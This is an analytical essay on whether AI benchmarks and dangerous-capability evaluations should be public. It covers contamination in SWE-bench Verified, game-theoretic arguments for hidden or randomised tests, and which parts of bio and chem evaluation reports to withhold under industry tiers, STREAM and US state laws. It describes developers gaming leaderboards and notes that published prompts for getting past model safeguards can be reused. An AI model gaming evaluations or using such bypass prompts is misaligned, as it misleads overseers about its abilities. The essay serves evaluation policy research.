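OpenAI examined only tasks that its model kept failing, so the 59.4% flaw rate can't be extrapolated to the other 362. Even if all of those are sound, the 82 flawed tasks make up 16.4% of the 500. A model that failed all 82 could score at most 83.6%, and the best model had already scored 80.9%.

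The contamination came to light because some models solved tasks they were expected to fail. GPT-5.2 solved 31 that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the checks required a setting called `edit_only` that the description did not explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the setting from the software's release notes. The 31 tasks are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the industry's gain over the previous six months, though the two figures may be unrelated.

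OpenAI then looked for contamination in other models. It gave GPT-5 each task with its solution and had it question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview for up to 15 turns to see what they could recall. One AI judge rated how much each had revealed, and another checked that GPT-5 hadn't given the answer away. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks, and Claude Opus 4.5 recited a programmer's comment word for word. OpenAI published examples but no count, so the audit shows that contamination happened but not how many points it added.

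Because the test is public, anyone who doubts OpenAI, which competes with two of the companies whose models it tested, can check the `get_annotation` task themselves. Publication also let other researchers find faults, including the opposite one. *UTBoost*, a 2025 study Liu cites, showed that weak checks in SWE-bench let wrong fixes pass and that adding better checks changed the rankings. The owner of a private test could run the same kind of audit, but readers would have to trust the audit as well as the test.

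OpenAI recommended that everyone move to the public part of a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, where it had found fewer and milder signs of contamination. Scores on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months when OpenAI audited them. It withdrew the recommendation after the audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Using newer questions had reduced leakage but had not fixed the bad checks, which someone has to find by reading them.

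### Public tests wear out

SWE-bench Verified's faults were public, but so were its solutions, and the models learned them. A fully public test is useful only for a limited time, which is the most serious problem for people who want everything published.

In *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks*, Hasan, Babar and colleagues (2025) deliberately cheated on HELM to show how much cheating can inflate scores. They trained tiny models on the questions and answers from nine of the ten tests in HELM's shorter version, then ran them on all ten. One model with 69 million parameters beat the best listed model on all nine tests it had trained on. On knowledge questions it scored 88.5%, compared with 80.9% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On the tenth test, which it hadn't seen, it scored zero, while Claude scored 97.2%.

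No serious developer would release a model like that, and anyone who tried a fresh question would catch it at once. The more likely danger is a good model whose score is a few points too high, which is much harder to spot. Liang and colleagues, who built HELM, knew about the problem from the start and wrote in 2022 that they had only a limited understanding of how contaminated the models they tested were.

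Cheng and colleagues propose publishing everything about a test, but only after it has been used. The test's author first publishes a digital fingerprint of the questions and the scoring code. Each registered model takes the test once. The test is then retired, and the questions, answers, scores and reviews all become public. Anyone can check the questions and code against the fingerprint, so the author can't change either unnoticed after seeing who did well. Scores are harder to compare under this system, because a model that arrives in June gets different questions from one that arrived in March. Testing all models on the same day would avoid this, but developers would have to wait.

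Another option is to keep adding new tests, which takes money and people. ARC Prize aims to release a new version roughly every year. HELM has stopped adding tests. According to Stanford CRFM's *Maintenance Mode Policy*, volunteers have maintained the code since 1 June 2026, and the leaderboards will stay online but receive no new evaluations. Princeton has also paused adding new models to HAL. An academic group that publishes everything has no private test set to license, so someone else has to pay for new questions.

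There are also simple ways to slow the leak of published material into training data. HAL encrypts its logs and publishes the password in a script on its website. Anyone can open the logs, but a program that copies web pages in bulk gets only scrambled text. The encryption does not stop a developer who wants to cheat.

The last reply is that developers should report how much of a public test appeared in their training data. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, examined 30 models and found that only nine had any such report. Four of the nine came with openly licensed training data, so outsiders could measure the overlap themselves, and the developers of the other five published their method and figures. The researchers got information on three more models by asking developers directly. Outsiders can't measure the overlap for the remaining models without the training data, and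 Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* found in 2025 that companies were still secretive about it.

This seems a modest request, since a percentage reveals very little about how a company trains its models and the company already has everything it needs to calculate it. But a low figure would not show that a model had no help from its training data. Release notes helped GPT-5.2 with `edit_only`, and a search of the training data for the task's wording would probably have missed them.

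## The case for hiding the test so that it cannot be gamed

Public tests become less useful over time because developers can read them, and many test makers have concluded that developers shouldn't see the questions. The organisers of a session at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, argued that contamination is "impossible by design" if a model has never been exposed to a test. They wanted private tests to run under controlled conditions and change continually, because labs optimise for the tests they can see and report the results that make them look good.

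After finding contamination in SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI warned that a misleading test can distort rankings and also safety cases, which are developers' arguments that a model is safe enough to release.

### The reasons test makers give

Artificial Analysis makes a more modest claim than the ICLR organisers, saying that giving private questions more weight "reduces the ability for labs to game evaluations".

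Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Introducing FrontierCode* that Cognition also does not plan to release its coding tasks, because it wants to avoid contamination. Maintainers of the open-source projects wrote the tasks and spent more than 40 hours on each, so the original 150 took at least 6,000 hours, or about three years of one person's full-time work. If Cognition published the tasks, the next generation of models could train on them. The company offers instead to run the test for any developer that wants a score.

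According to Truong and colleagues, Scale AI also bars models from its SEAL leaderboards if they may already have seen the private questions through a developer's online service.

The practice is older than language models. NIST tested face recognition systems in 2006 on images that the vendors had not seen, and it often keeps such images secret even after a test ends, so that later entrants get no advantage.

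### Why unpredictability discourages gaming

Economists and computer scientists have studied this problem in a field called strategic classification, which treats it as a game in which the tester moves first. The tester announces a rule for accepting or rejecting people, and people then change what the tester sees whenever that leaves them better off. A sensible tester chooses the rule with those changes in mind. In AI, the test maker moves first and the developer responds by tuning a model to the test.

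*The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020) gives an example in which applicants score from 1 to 100 and only those at 50 or above are qualified. Faking each extra point takes effort worth a third of the value of acceptance. If the pass mark is 50, applicants at 48 and 49 fake their way in. If the tester raises it to 52, faking is no longer worthwhile for any unqualified applicant, and the tester makes no mistakes. But the qualified applicants at 50 and 51 now have to fake points too. With one applicant at each score, those two together waste effort worth one acceptance.

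A lottery does better in this example. Suppose the tester accepts everyone at 51 or above, gives applicants at 50 a two-thirds chance and those at 49 a one-third chance, and rejects the rest. Each faked point now raises the chance of acceptance by at most a third, which is only enough to offset the effort of faking it, so nobody bothers. The tester sometimes misjudges applicants at 49 and 50, losing two thirds of one correct decision on average, but nobody wastes effort on faking.

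Braverman and Garg measure a rule's efficiency as its accuracy minus the effort that qualified people waste. They show that the most efficient rule must use randomness and that, under fairly general assumptions about costs, it gives nobody a reason to fake. Truong and colleagues apply this to AI. If a test draws on hidden and changing questions, the same model can get different scores on different days, so tuning it to the test only slightly improves its chance of a good score.

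The tester, however, publishes every probability in the lottery in advance, and only the result of the draw is unknown. Braverman and Garg dismiss keeping the rule itself secret as impractical, because some information will leak and the public increasingly wants to know how such rules work. Their result therefore supports unpredictable tests more than undisclosed ones.

### Hidden weights and a two-skill example

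Jeremy Bentham argued in 1830 that if civil service exam candidates can't know which part of the syllabus will come up, they have to study all of it. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018) quote him and model the idea in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*.

One motivating case for hiding the test is the U.S. News ranking of American law schools, a composite index with public weights. In 2013 it gave 40% of the weight to reputation, 25% to selectivity, 20% to graduates' jobs and 15% to resources. Law schools have gamed the ranking by cutting full-time places to raise their median entry scores and by creating jobs for their own graduates.

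In the model, an employer pays a worker for two tasks and wants both done. The worker knows which task is easier for him, but the employer doesn't. If the employer publishes the pay rates, the worker concentrates on whichever task pays best for the effort. The employer can instead announce that a coin toss will decide which task counts more. A worker who dislikes risk then does some of both as insurance.

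The same reasoning applies to a developer with ten units of effort to divide between coding and science. Suppose to begin with that a unit of effort adds one point to either skill. If the developer knows that coding counts for 80% of the score and science for 20%, a unit spent on coding adds 0.8 to the score and one spent on science adds 0.2. So the developer puts all ten units into coding, and the model scores 8 but gets no better at science.

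Now suppose the weights are equally likely to be 80/20 or 20/80. Ten units of coding produce a score of either 8 or 2, while five units of each always produce a 5. Both choices average 5, so a developer that dislikes risk splits its effort evenly.

But most developers will find one skill easier than the other. If each unit of effort adds 1 point to coding but only 0.8 to science, specialising in coding still averages 5, while the even split averages 4.5. How much science the developer does then depends on how much it dislikes risk. One way to measure this is to ask what guaranteed score it would accept in place of a coin toss between 8 and 2.

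| Developer that finds coding easier | Effort if weights are known to be 80/20 | Effort if weights may be 80/20 or 20/80 |
|---|---|---|
| Would accept a certain 3.8 | 10 coding, 0 science | 5.6 coding, 4.4 science |
| Would accept a certain 4.6 | 10 coding, 0 science | 7.9 coding, 2.1 science |
| Doesn't mind risk, so wants the full 5 | 10 coding, 0 science | 10 coding, 0 science |

The first two rows follow from a formula in the paper, in which the gap between the two skills is ln[(λ − k) / (1 − kλ)] divided by rβ(1 − k). Here λ is how many times more effort the harder skill takes (1.25), β is the larger weight (0.8), k is the smaller weight divided by the larger (0.25), and r is how strongly the developer dislikes risk. The developer that would accept 3.8 has an r of 0.3, which gives a gap of 2.1 points, between 5.6 points of coding and 3.5 of science.

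Hiding the weights has no effect on the developer in the last row, or on any developer if the possible weights are too similar. For example, if the weights are either 55/45 or 45/55, a unit of coding adds 0.45 and a unit of science adds 0.44 even when science counts for more. Coding adds more either way, so the developer has no reason to hedge.

The tester also has to want balanced skills, because the specialist ends up with more skill in total (10 points) than the cautious developer in the first row (9.1). Hiding the weights is worthwhile only if the tester values a point in the weaker skill more than 1.25 points in the stronger one.

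If the tester knew that this developer found coding easier, it could publish weights of about 44/56. The developer would then gain as much from working on science as on coding, and would have no reason to neglect either. But a rival that found science easier would put all its effort into science under those weights. Ederer and colleagues prove that no published set of weights can get both developers to work on both skills. Offering them a choice of weightings doesn't help, because at least one will pick the option that rewards what it already does well. The model's case for hiding the test therefore depends on the developer knowing more than the tester about its own strengths.

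The proof covers only scores that are weighted sums. A tester could instead publish a rule that the final score is the lower of the two skill scores. The developer would then put 4.4 units into coding and 5.6 into science to reach about 4.4 points on both, without the tester hiding anything. Ederer and colleagues accept that a complex enough public formula could beat their lottery, but argue that people find such formulas hard to follow. Taking the lower score is easy to follow, though it doesn't measure how good the model is at its stronger skill.

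The model fits current AI indices only loosely. The Artificial Analysis index has public weights and many secret questions, the opposite of the model's arrangement. A developer trying to raise its score could see that four of the nine tests carry 60% of the weight. Bentham's exam is a closer parallel, with each topic treated as a separate task. Ederer and colleagues also study jobs with many tasks, and find that rewarding a random few has the same kind of effect as making the weights more uneven.

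### When announcing the test works better

The economist Edward Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, asks whether a city should tell drivers where the police are. If there are very few police, announcing their locations can work better than keeping them secret. Drivers who don't know where the police are will take their chances and speed everywhere, while drivers who do know will at least slow down on those roads. In July 2004 the California Highway Patrol did much the same when it announced that it would look for drunk drivers on 250 miles of Interstate 80.

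An earlier version of the work, *Speeding, Tax Fraud, and Teaching to the Test* (2004), applies the same arithmetic to exams. If an exam covers m topics out of n, and a student loses K for each tested topic they don't know, then a student who doesn't know which topics will come up expects to lose K × m/n for each topic they skip. The student learns everything if the effort of learning a topic is less than that and learns nothing if it is more. Announcing the topics raises the expected loss to K for those m topics and lowers it to zero for the rest.

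Suppose an exam covers ten of 100 topics, and a student loses 50 for each tested topic they haven't learned. If the exam topics are secret, the expected loss is 5 for each topic the student hasn't learned.

| Cost of learning one topic | Topics learned if the ten are secret | Topics learned if the ten are announced |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 | 10 |
| 20 | 0 | 10 |
| 60 | 0 | 0 |

In the middle case, a secret exam would need more than 40 questions before it motivated anyone. Lazear also allows a compromise in which the examiner announces a pool of topics but not which ones will be on the exam. With a pool of 24, the expected loss per topic is about 21, just enough to make the student learn all 24.

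This favours secrecy for most of what the big indices measure. Leading developers have large budgets and very much want their models to be good at coding, so they resemble the students in the first row. The argument is weaker for abilities that are expensive to build and bring in little money, such as fluency in a language with few paying users. A developer might ignore these unless a tester announced that they would count.

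Lazear's result doesn't justify publishing the actual questions, though, because a model that memorises the answers may have learned nothing else. The result does apply to announcing topics, since a student who learns an announced topic knows something useful. It also applies to the rare tests where every item matters in itself, like a spelling test on ten words that children are supposed to learn.

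### Where the argument can fail

Whether hiding a test helps depends largely on how developers respond to it. Braverman and Garg assume that changing one's score leaves one's true ability unchanged. In the model of Ederer and colleagues, the effort is real but too much of it goes to one task. Training on leaked answers looks more like the first case, and concentrating on coding because an index weights it heavily looks more like the second. If developers respond to a public test mostly by making their models better at what it measures, secrecy hinders that improvement. Truong and colleagues concede that transparency can be the better policy under that assumption.

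The hidden-weights model also depends on developers disliking risk, and leaderboards may encourage them to take it. Suppose that only models scoring above 7 get press coverage and new customers. In the example where both skills are equally easy, splitting effort evenly always scores 5, while putting everything into coding scores 8 half of the time. A developer that cares mainly about coming first would therefore gamble on one skill even when the weights are hidden. Meta reportedly tried 27 versions of Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena and published the best, which suggests that at least some developers seek out lucky scores. A developer has more reason to spread its effort if it sells to cautious businesses, which might drop a model for failing at one kind of work.

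The questions also have to stay secret over time. Truong and colleagues point out that a student who takes the SAT remembers a few questions and can't spread them far, while a developer can log every word of a test that its model takes through the developer's own online service. A developer that submits enough versions of its model can also learn something about the hidden questions from the scores alone.

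A secret that only some developers know may be worse than no secret. Suppose that, in the example where both skills are equally easy, one of two equally good developers finds out that the weights will be 80/20 and scores 8. The other is cautious because it doesn't know the weights, and scores 5. With public weights, both would have scored 8. The leak creates a 3-point gap that readers of the leaderboard can't explain.

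Some test makers could create such a gap. Cognition trains its own software engineering models, and its researchers reviewed every FrontierCode task by hand. This doesn't mean that Cognition trains on the tasks, but its rivals have to trust that it doesn't. It offers to test anyone's model, but its rivals still know less about the test than it does. Truong and colleagues raise a similar worry about Scale AI, which runs SEAL and also prepares training data for clients. Even if no question leaks, that training data may resemble the test closely enough to help the clients' models.

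### Changing the questions

Supporters of private tests mostly answer these objections by changing the questions regularly. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis updated AA-Omniscience, its test of factual recall. It removed questions that had become too easy or that appeared in the public sample, rewrote faulty ones and added new ones. Models scored 2 points lower on average, and the median change was 0.6, so the update didn't disrupt the scale much.

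Replacing a few facts takes less work than replacing a coding task. FrontierCode 2.0 has 132 tasks, and writing a fresh set at the original rate of 40 hours each would take about 5,300 hours. Some testers reduce the work by generating questions automatically from templates, so each model gets new ones. This works better for arithmetic than for a business project with thousands of source files.

Testers can also show each developer only part of the test. Kaggle, a site that hosts machine-learning competitions, gives entrants feedback on public data while they work and decides the final ranking on a hidden set. Another approach is to draw a random subset of questions for each run. If a tester has 1,000 questions and uses 100 at a time, a developer that records its runs will have seen 10% of the questions after one run and about 65% after ten. Random draws slow this exposure, but the tester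 still has to write new questions eventually. They also add noise, because a model that would get 60% on the full set will typically score about 5 points above or below that on any one draw. Giving competing models the same draw makes the comparison between them less noisy.

A tester that promises to randomize may be tempted to break that promise. In Braverman and Garg's lottery nobody fakes, so the tester can see who is at 49 and who is at 50, and would do better by accepting one and rejecting the other. Once applicants expect this, they have a reason to fake again. The owner of an AI test is similarly tempted to use the same well-chosen questions for every model, which makes comparisons cleaner but also makes the test easier to game. When many testers judge the same applicants, each has even less reason to keep randomizing, since the others share the benefit. Braverman and Garg suggest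 giving testers noisier information, because that is easier to stick to than a promise to ignore accurate information.

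## The case for withholding hazardous detail

Writing new questions helps when a developer has trained on the old ones, but not when the questions themselves are dangerous to publish. Some tests measure how much a model would help somebody carry out a biological, chemical or cyber attack, and a realistic one has to contain some of the information an attacker wants. Its answer key may hold knowledge that few people have, its choice of questions can reveal which steps experts think are hardest, and its results can show which model would help an attacker most.

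*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes the resulting trade-off between openness, which allows accountability, and secrecy, which protects against people who would exploit the knowledge. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, also warns of "attention hazards". A report may interest someone in a kind of attack they hadn't considered, even if it doesn't explain how to carry it out. Redaction doesn't help much with that, because the headline finding itself attracts attention.

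### What an attacker could learn from each part

A risk report usually begins with a threat model, which describes who might attack, how, and where AI would help. The sample text in *STREAM (ChemBio)* describes a hypothetical small group with at most an undergraduate science degree and about $15,000, trying to make one of the most tightly controlled pathogens. An attacker would learn nothing from this description, but a complete threat model would go through the attack step by step and note where people tend to fail, which is close to a plan.

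Whether a test's task list is dangerous to publish depends on the kind of test. The mildest kind in the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) compares a new model with an older one that the developer already considers safe, often on public benchmarks, so the list reveals nothing new. A "bottleneck" assessment tests the particular skills that experts believe a novice would have to acquire to make a weapon. The Forum's example, laboratory technique, is too general to be harmful, but an attacker could use a ranked list of specific techniques to decide where to spend time and money. In a threat simulation, novices work through a stand-in for a long part of an attack, some with the model's help and some without. The full instructions for that simulation would be the most dangerous to publish.

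Although more realistic tests provide better evidence, developers can be less open about them. A public quiz can show that a model is weaker than its predecessor, but only something like a simulation can show directly how much a strong model would help a novice.

A total score doesn't reveal any techniques, though it might steer an attacker towards a particular model. This matters little for the best-known commercial models, which an attacker would probably try anyway, but more for downloadable models, because users can strip out their safeguards and the developer can't recall them. A breakdown by topic is more sensitive because it shows which stage of the work the model is best at.

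Thresholds are the scores at which a developer would start to treat a model as dangerous. An attacker gains almost nothing from knowing them, and the industry has published some of its thinking on them. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) describes what it calls an emerging consensus on a core threshold for biology. Expert baselines, the scores of human specialists on the same test, are nearly as safe to publish, though it may be necessary to leave out the specialists' names and perhaps a breakdown of which steps they failed.

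A model's failures can be the most dangerous part of an evaluation report. If the report lists the steps on which the model gave bad advice, an attacker learns where to get help from a person instead. If it includes a prompt that got past the model's safeguards, anyone can use that prompt the same day. Full transcripts can contain both. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) warns that transcripts can also reveal facts about specific pathogens, and suggests redacting them, sharing them only with evaluators who have strong security, or using non-disclosure agreements.

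Some of this danger fades with time. Publishing a prompt does much less harm once the developer has blocked it on its own service. The same is true of a hacking exercise once everyone has patched the software flaw it relies on. Pathogens cannot be patched, so hazardous details about biology have to stay secret longer than most details about hacking.

### What developers hold back

The industry's most complete statement of what to withhold is the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* (March 2025). It sorts the contents of a biological evaluation into what developers should publish, what they should share within trusted networks of experts and agencies, and what should stay with the few parties that need it.

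The public tier includes the research question, the general method, the participants' backgrounds, full results on public benchmarks, a high-level account of results on private ones, the study's limitations, and one example question with the dangerous parts removed. Trusted networks get complete threat models, detailed methods and detailed interpretation of results. Specific weaknesses in a model stay private until the developer fixes them or a set time passes, such as 12 months. Private datasets also stay private.

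The Forum calls the scheme precautionary, because information moves to a wider audience only when there is high confidence that it will do no harm. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to publish, whereas people who want everything published would put it on whoever wants to withhold. Since neither side can usually prove much, who bears the burden often decides whether the information is published.

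How much a developer publishes can also depend on what its tests find. Some experts told the Forum that a developer claiming its model lacks a dangerous ability should be more open than usual, because there is less to withhold and outsiders need to check the claim. If the model has crossed a threshold, the Forum accepts that researchers may publish little more than the overall risk level. This makes sense for security, but it leaves the public with the least information about the riskiest models.

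The Frontier Model Forum applies similar caution to its own work. According to its *AI-Bio Workstream*, it publishes material on AI and biological threats there only after domain experts have reviewed it.

Individual companies' reports broadly follow this pattern. The 2026 preparedness report for Code World Model, for example, describes roughly what each group of biology tests covers without including the dangerous questions.

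Such descriptions vary a lot in quality. Anthropic's May 2025 report on Claude Opus 4 included a private set of 33 "Bioweapons knowledge questions", which it described as covering biological weapons and steps in making them. Reed and colleagues point out that readers can't tell from this whether the test asked for simple facts or for planning, or how technical the answers had to be. One redacted example would have helped, and OpenAI had already published one for a similar test in 2024. The number of questions is useful because it lets readers estimate the sampling error. With only 33, a model that would get half of such questions right in the long run will typically score about 9 points above or below 50%.

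### How STREAM separates the two

STREAM is meant to get more of this published without the dangerous parts. Researchers from Stanford, the research centre GovAI, and the evaluation groups METR and SecureBio wrote it, and 23 experts from government, companies, universities and nonprofits commented on drafts. They limited the first version, from August 2025, to chemical and biological benchmarks, but think it would be fairly easy to extend to cyberattacks.

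The STREAM standard has 28 criteria in six groups. They cover what threat a test relates to, how its makers built and graded it, how the testers drew out the model's best performance, how the model scored, how people scored, and how the developer interpreted the results. Meeting the minimum for a criterion earns half a point, and meeting it in full earns one. For the criterion on example questions, a developer earns half a point by publishing one question and answer with major parts blacked out, and the full point by also saying whether the question is typical of the test. STREAM's sample text, for instance, places the question in the 54th percentile for difficulty.

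The invented samples in STREAM also show how much a reader can learn from test results without any biological detail that would help someone grow a virus. In one, a score below 60% counts as strong evidence that a model can't give expert help in the laboratory, because science undergraduates scored 60%. In another, a fictional model averages 47.3%, or 52.6% with extra software support. With more computing time as well, and counting the best of five attempts, it reaches 63.7%. The samples don't all describe the same test, but if they did, whether the model scored below 60% would depend on how hard the testers had tried. A developer that published only the 47.3% would have left out the most important fact about the model, which is that it can score above 60%.

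A developer can leave out a dangerous detail or a company secret and still earn the credit if it gives the information to an independent party, such as a government AI institute, and prints that party's statement about it in the report. The drafters also removed or changed criteria that biosecurity experts had flagged as risky.

STREAM and the Frontier Model Forum agree on most points, but not on the methods testers use to elicit a model's best performance.

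| Part | What STREAM asks developers to publish | Who should see it under the Forum's tiers |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model | Type of attacker, route and the AI ability of concern | The full version goes to trusted networks |
| Questions | The number, the format and one example, redacted if needed | One redacted example is public, private sets go to those who need them |
| Scores | Average or best result, margin of error and number of runs | High-level findings are public, sensitive analysis goes to trusted networks |
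| Thresholds | Scores that would rule a danger in or out | General risk levels are public |
| Expert baselines | Number of experts, qualifications, recruitment and scores | Public |
| Methods for getting the best out of a model | Prompts, tools and computing limits, in detail for full credit | Trusted networks, with perhaps a rough summary in public |
| Ways past safeguards | How hard testers tried, with the details going to a third party | The developer and those who need to know, until there is a fix |

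The Forum says many experts wanted the methods made public, but it found too little agreement to recommend this. It fears that describing them would draw attention to a dangerous ability and help people reproduce it. However, these details account for the difference between 47% and 64% in the example above. The hours testers spent, the number of attempts and the kinds of tool they used seem safe to publish in nearly every case. For a specialised tool that makes a model much better at a dangerous task, though, a third party's statement is probably the best the public can get.

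STREAM grades only how well a test is reported. A developer could fully describe a poorly designed test and score well, so a high score doesn't mean that a model is safe, and STREAM's creators warn against reading it that way.

### What the law lets developers leave out

Until recently all of this was voluntary. John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) lists three US states with laws on the most advanced models, California, New York and Illinois.

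California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of advanced models with revenue above $500 million to publish their safety frameworks (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025, archived copy of the act). With each new model, they must also publish summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. The act defines catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

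A developer may redact these documents where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must then describe "the character and justification of the redaction", as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted text for five years. The clause doesn't require the developer to show that text to anyone. Companies also send the state's emergency services office a summary of the risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. The public can't obtain these summaries through records requests.

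The duty to explain redactions may matter less than it appears. The act requires only summaries of risk assessments, so a developer that wants to keep its task list private can leave it out of the summary and have no redaction to explain. The act forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, and a short summary can still be accurate.

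New York's RAISE Act has almost the same redaction clause, including the five-year rule, in the version printed in January (New York State Senate, 2026). The governor signed the amendments in March, and they take effect on 1 January 2027 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). They replaced a text that would have made developers describe their testing procedure "in detail" (New York State Senate, 2025). The current text still requires detail on how a company defines and assesses its thresholds, but for each model it requires only summaries, as California does. In November, the state's attorney general set up a unit to enforce the act (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

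Illinois goes further by requiring outside audits. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) explains that from 2028 large developers must hire an independent auditor every year and give it unredacted versions of everything they publish under the act. Developers may make the auditor read the material on site and forbid copying or taking notes. They must publish the audit report, again with redactions, within 30 days. This at least means that someone outside the company will have read the redacted passages. But the auditor's main job is to check that the company complied with the act, which is narrower than checking whether its risk judgement was right.

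Developers who sign the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI give the AI Office, the EU's regulator for these models, their full safety framework and a full report on each model. They publish summaries where these are needed to assess or reduce large-scale risks, and can cut anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. The EU regulator therefore receives far more information than a Californian one, though the public may receive no more than it does under California's rules.

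Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, consider the same choice for models that a company uses only in-house, where there is little outside oversight. They weigh the benefits and risks of disclosing information on capabilities, usage, safeguards and governance, and intend the result to guide both public system cards and private reports to regulators.

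### Hazard as a cover for other reasons

Critics object that "too dangerous to publish" is easy to claim. A redacted passage might contain a pathogen's name, a commercially valuable training technique, or a bad test result, and a reader can't tell which.

Safety and commercial reasons for withholding detail are hard to separate in the industry's own documents. The Frontier Model Forum recommends keeping some training data private, citing misuse, commercial concerns and attention hazards together. Its report on outside assessors says exact replication may be impossible where techniques would reveal sensitive information or depend on company secrets. California's law allows redactions to protect trade secrets and public safety alike. Anthropic said it redacted most of METR's best evidence on research speed because the evidence could help other developers go faster. That may be a real safety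 concern, but a company protecting its lead could give the same reason.

There is some evidence that developers leave out information that would be safe to publish. Google DeepMind's June 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model's biology and chemistry scores with those of earlier Gemini models but not with those of human experts. Reed and colleagues made that comparison using experts' scores from published papers. The model beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three, although the experts had faced a harder format on one test. The comparison affects how worried a reader should be, and the experts' scores were already public. Haste or embarrassment could equally explain the omission.

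The same comparison covered OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4 reports. All three companies failed to meet the same seven of the 23 applicable criteria, even in part, on any test. Besides leaving out example questions, none fully explained how testers tried to get the model's best performance, or said what specific results would have changed its conclusions. The testing methods could plausibly be sensitive, but it's hard to see how an attacker could use a sentence such as "we would have raised the risk level if the model had beaten the experts on two of these tests". The comparison covers only three reports from spring 2025, and Reed and colleagues thought that reporting was improving.

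Secrecy does the most damage when a company publishes only a verdict of "low risk." If the company's danger threshold is 60%, its model may have scored 20% or 59%, or it may have scored 64% on a test that the company then decided was unimportant. Readers have to take the verdict on trust. Publishing the threshold, the score, the number of questions and the testing conditions would let them tell these cases apart without revealing any of the questions.

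Defenders of withholding can reasonably reply that an outside party can read the hidden material and vouch for it, as STREAM proposes, and that the law makes companies label their redactions and forbids misleading claims about catastrophic risk. These safeguards help, but someone still has to read the withheld material. METR found in October 2026 that examples missing from the public version of an Anthropic risk report made the company's monitoring seem weaker than the published evidence had suggested.

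A few simple additions would make redactions harder to abuse. Reuel and colleagues want reports to explain how their publishers weighed openness against the risk of misuse. A developer could do this by stating whether each redaction protects public safety or a trade secret, without revealing what was redacted. Reuel and colleagues also ask what mechanisms, such as cryptographic commitments, support transparency when a publisher can't release everything. If a company published a digital fingerprint of its full report, an investigator who obtained the text four years later could check that nobody had changed it. California's five-year rule has no such safeguard in its redaction clause.

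### Whether publication has ever helped an attacker

The case for withholding hazardous detail would be much stronger if its supporters could point to someone who had used a published AI evaluation to do harm. The Frontier Model Forum's brief on reporting tiers argues for withholding at length but cites no such incident. It says only that reporting may increase the risks, and its argument rests on reasoning about what an attacker would find useful.

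The lack of known harm from published test details is weaker support for openness than it might seem. Detailed tests of this kind have existed for only a few years, serious biological attacks are rare, and an attacker who learned something from a system card would have no reason to say so. Publishers have also withheld the most hazardous material all along, which may be part of the reason no harm is known. Developers routinely use public question sets such as the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), and the Forum recommends publishing results on public benchmarks in full. But WMDP's questions are stand-ins for dangerous knowledge, so years of safe use are little evidence of what would happen if someone published the knowledge itself.

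Publishing a dangerous protocol could also do very great damage that the developer can't undo. Redacting a harmless one only leaves readers understanding one test a little less well, and the developer can release it later. This difference justifies caution about answer keys, detailed protocols and working methods of bypassing safeguards, even without a known case of harm. It is a weak reason to withhold sample sizes, thresholds or expert scores, because no one has described a plausible way for an attacker to benefit from them.

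For details that are neither clearly safe nor clearly hazardous to publish, such as a general list of tasks or the tools that testers gave the model, researchers could measure the danger. Developers already run studies in which novices attempt a harmless stand-in for part of an attack with and without a model. Researchers could use the same design to compare novices who had read a risk report with novices who had not. If those who had read it did no better, the developer could publish that kind of report with more confidence. However, a small study could miss a small effect, and the results might themselves need redacting.

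## The middle position: publish the design, keep the questions private

Preventing gaming and harm are both reasons to hide a test's questions, but neither gives much reason to hide what the test measures or how its makers built it. Truong and colleagues, most of them at Stanford, therefore recommend that test makers keep the content private and change it often, but publish the whole design, including the evidence that scores mean what people take them to mean.

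Supporters of this position argue that publishing a benchmark's design lets readers see when its label is misleading. A benchmark sold as a measure of general intelligence might mostly test coding or factual recall, and a buyer who saw only the scores would overrate the models that did well on it. Readers would also know who decided what to measure, which matters when the company running a test also sells services to the developers it ranks.

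### Two older tests with secret questions

The College Board, which runs the SAT, publishes studies of how well scores predict college grades, with separate results for demographic groups. Anyone can use those studies to judge the exam without seeing its questions, and the studies would show if scores stopped predicting grades. An AI test maker could similarly compare models' scores with how well the models later did real work, though developers might have replaced many of the models by the time the results were in.

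NIST keeps the images in its face recognition tests secret, but it publishes how often each algorithm matches images of two different people and how often it fails to match two images of the same person. In 2019 it also reported how the software's performance varied with race, age and sex, so outsiders learned about a serious problem without seeing the test images.

Truong and colleagues rate the design of the NIST tests as only moderately public because NIST gives few specifics about the tasks. They attribute much of NIST's credibility to its status as a government body with no commercial stake in the results. A company that made the same disclosures might therefore not earn the same trust.

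### Why an AI exam leaks more easily

Vendors submit their face recognition algorithms to NIST, so NIST never has to share its test images. In tests of commercial language models, the developer usually keeps the model and the tester sends every question to the developer's servers, which can store the full set in a single test run. The tester keeps the answer key, but this is little protection against a developer willing to pay experts to answer the stored questions.

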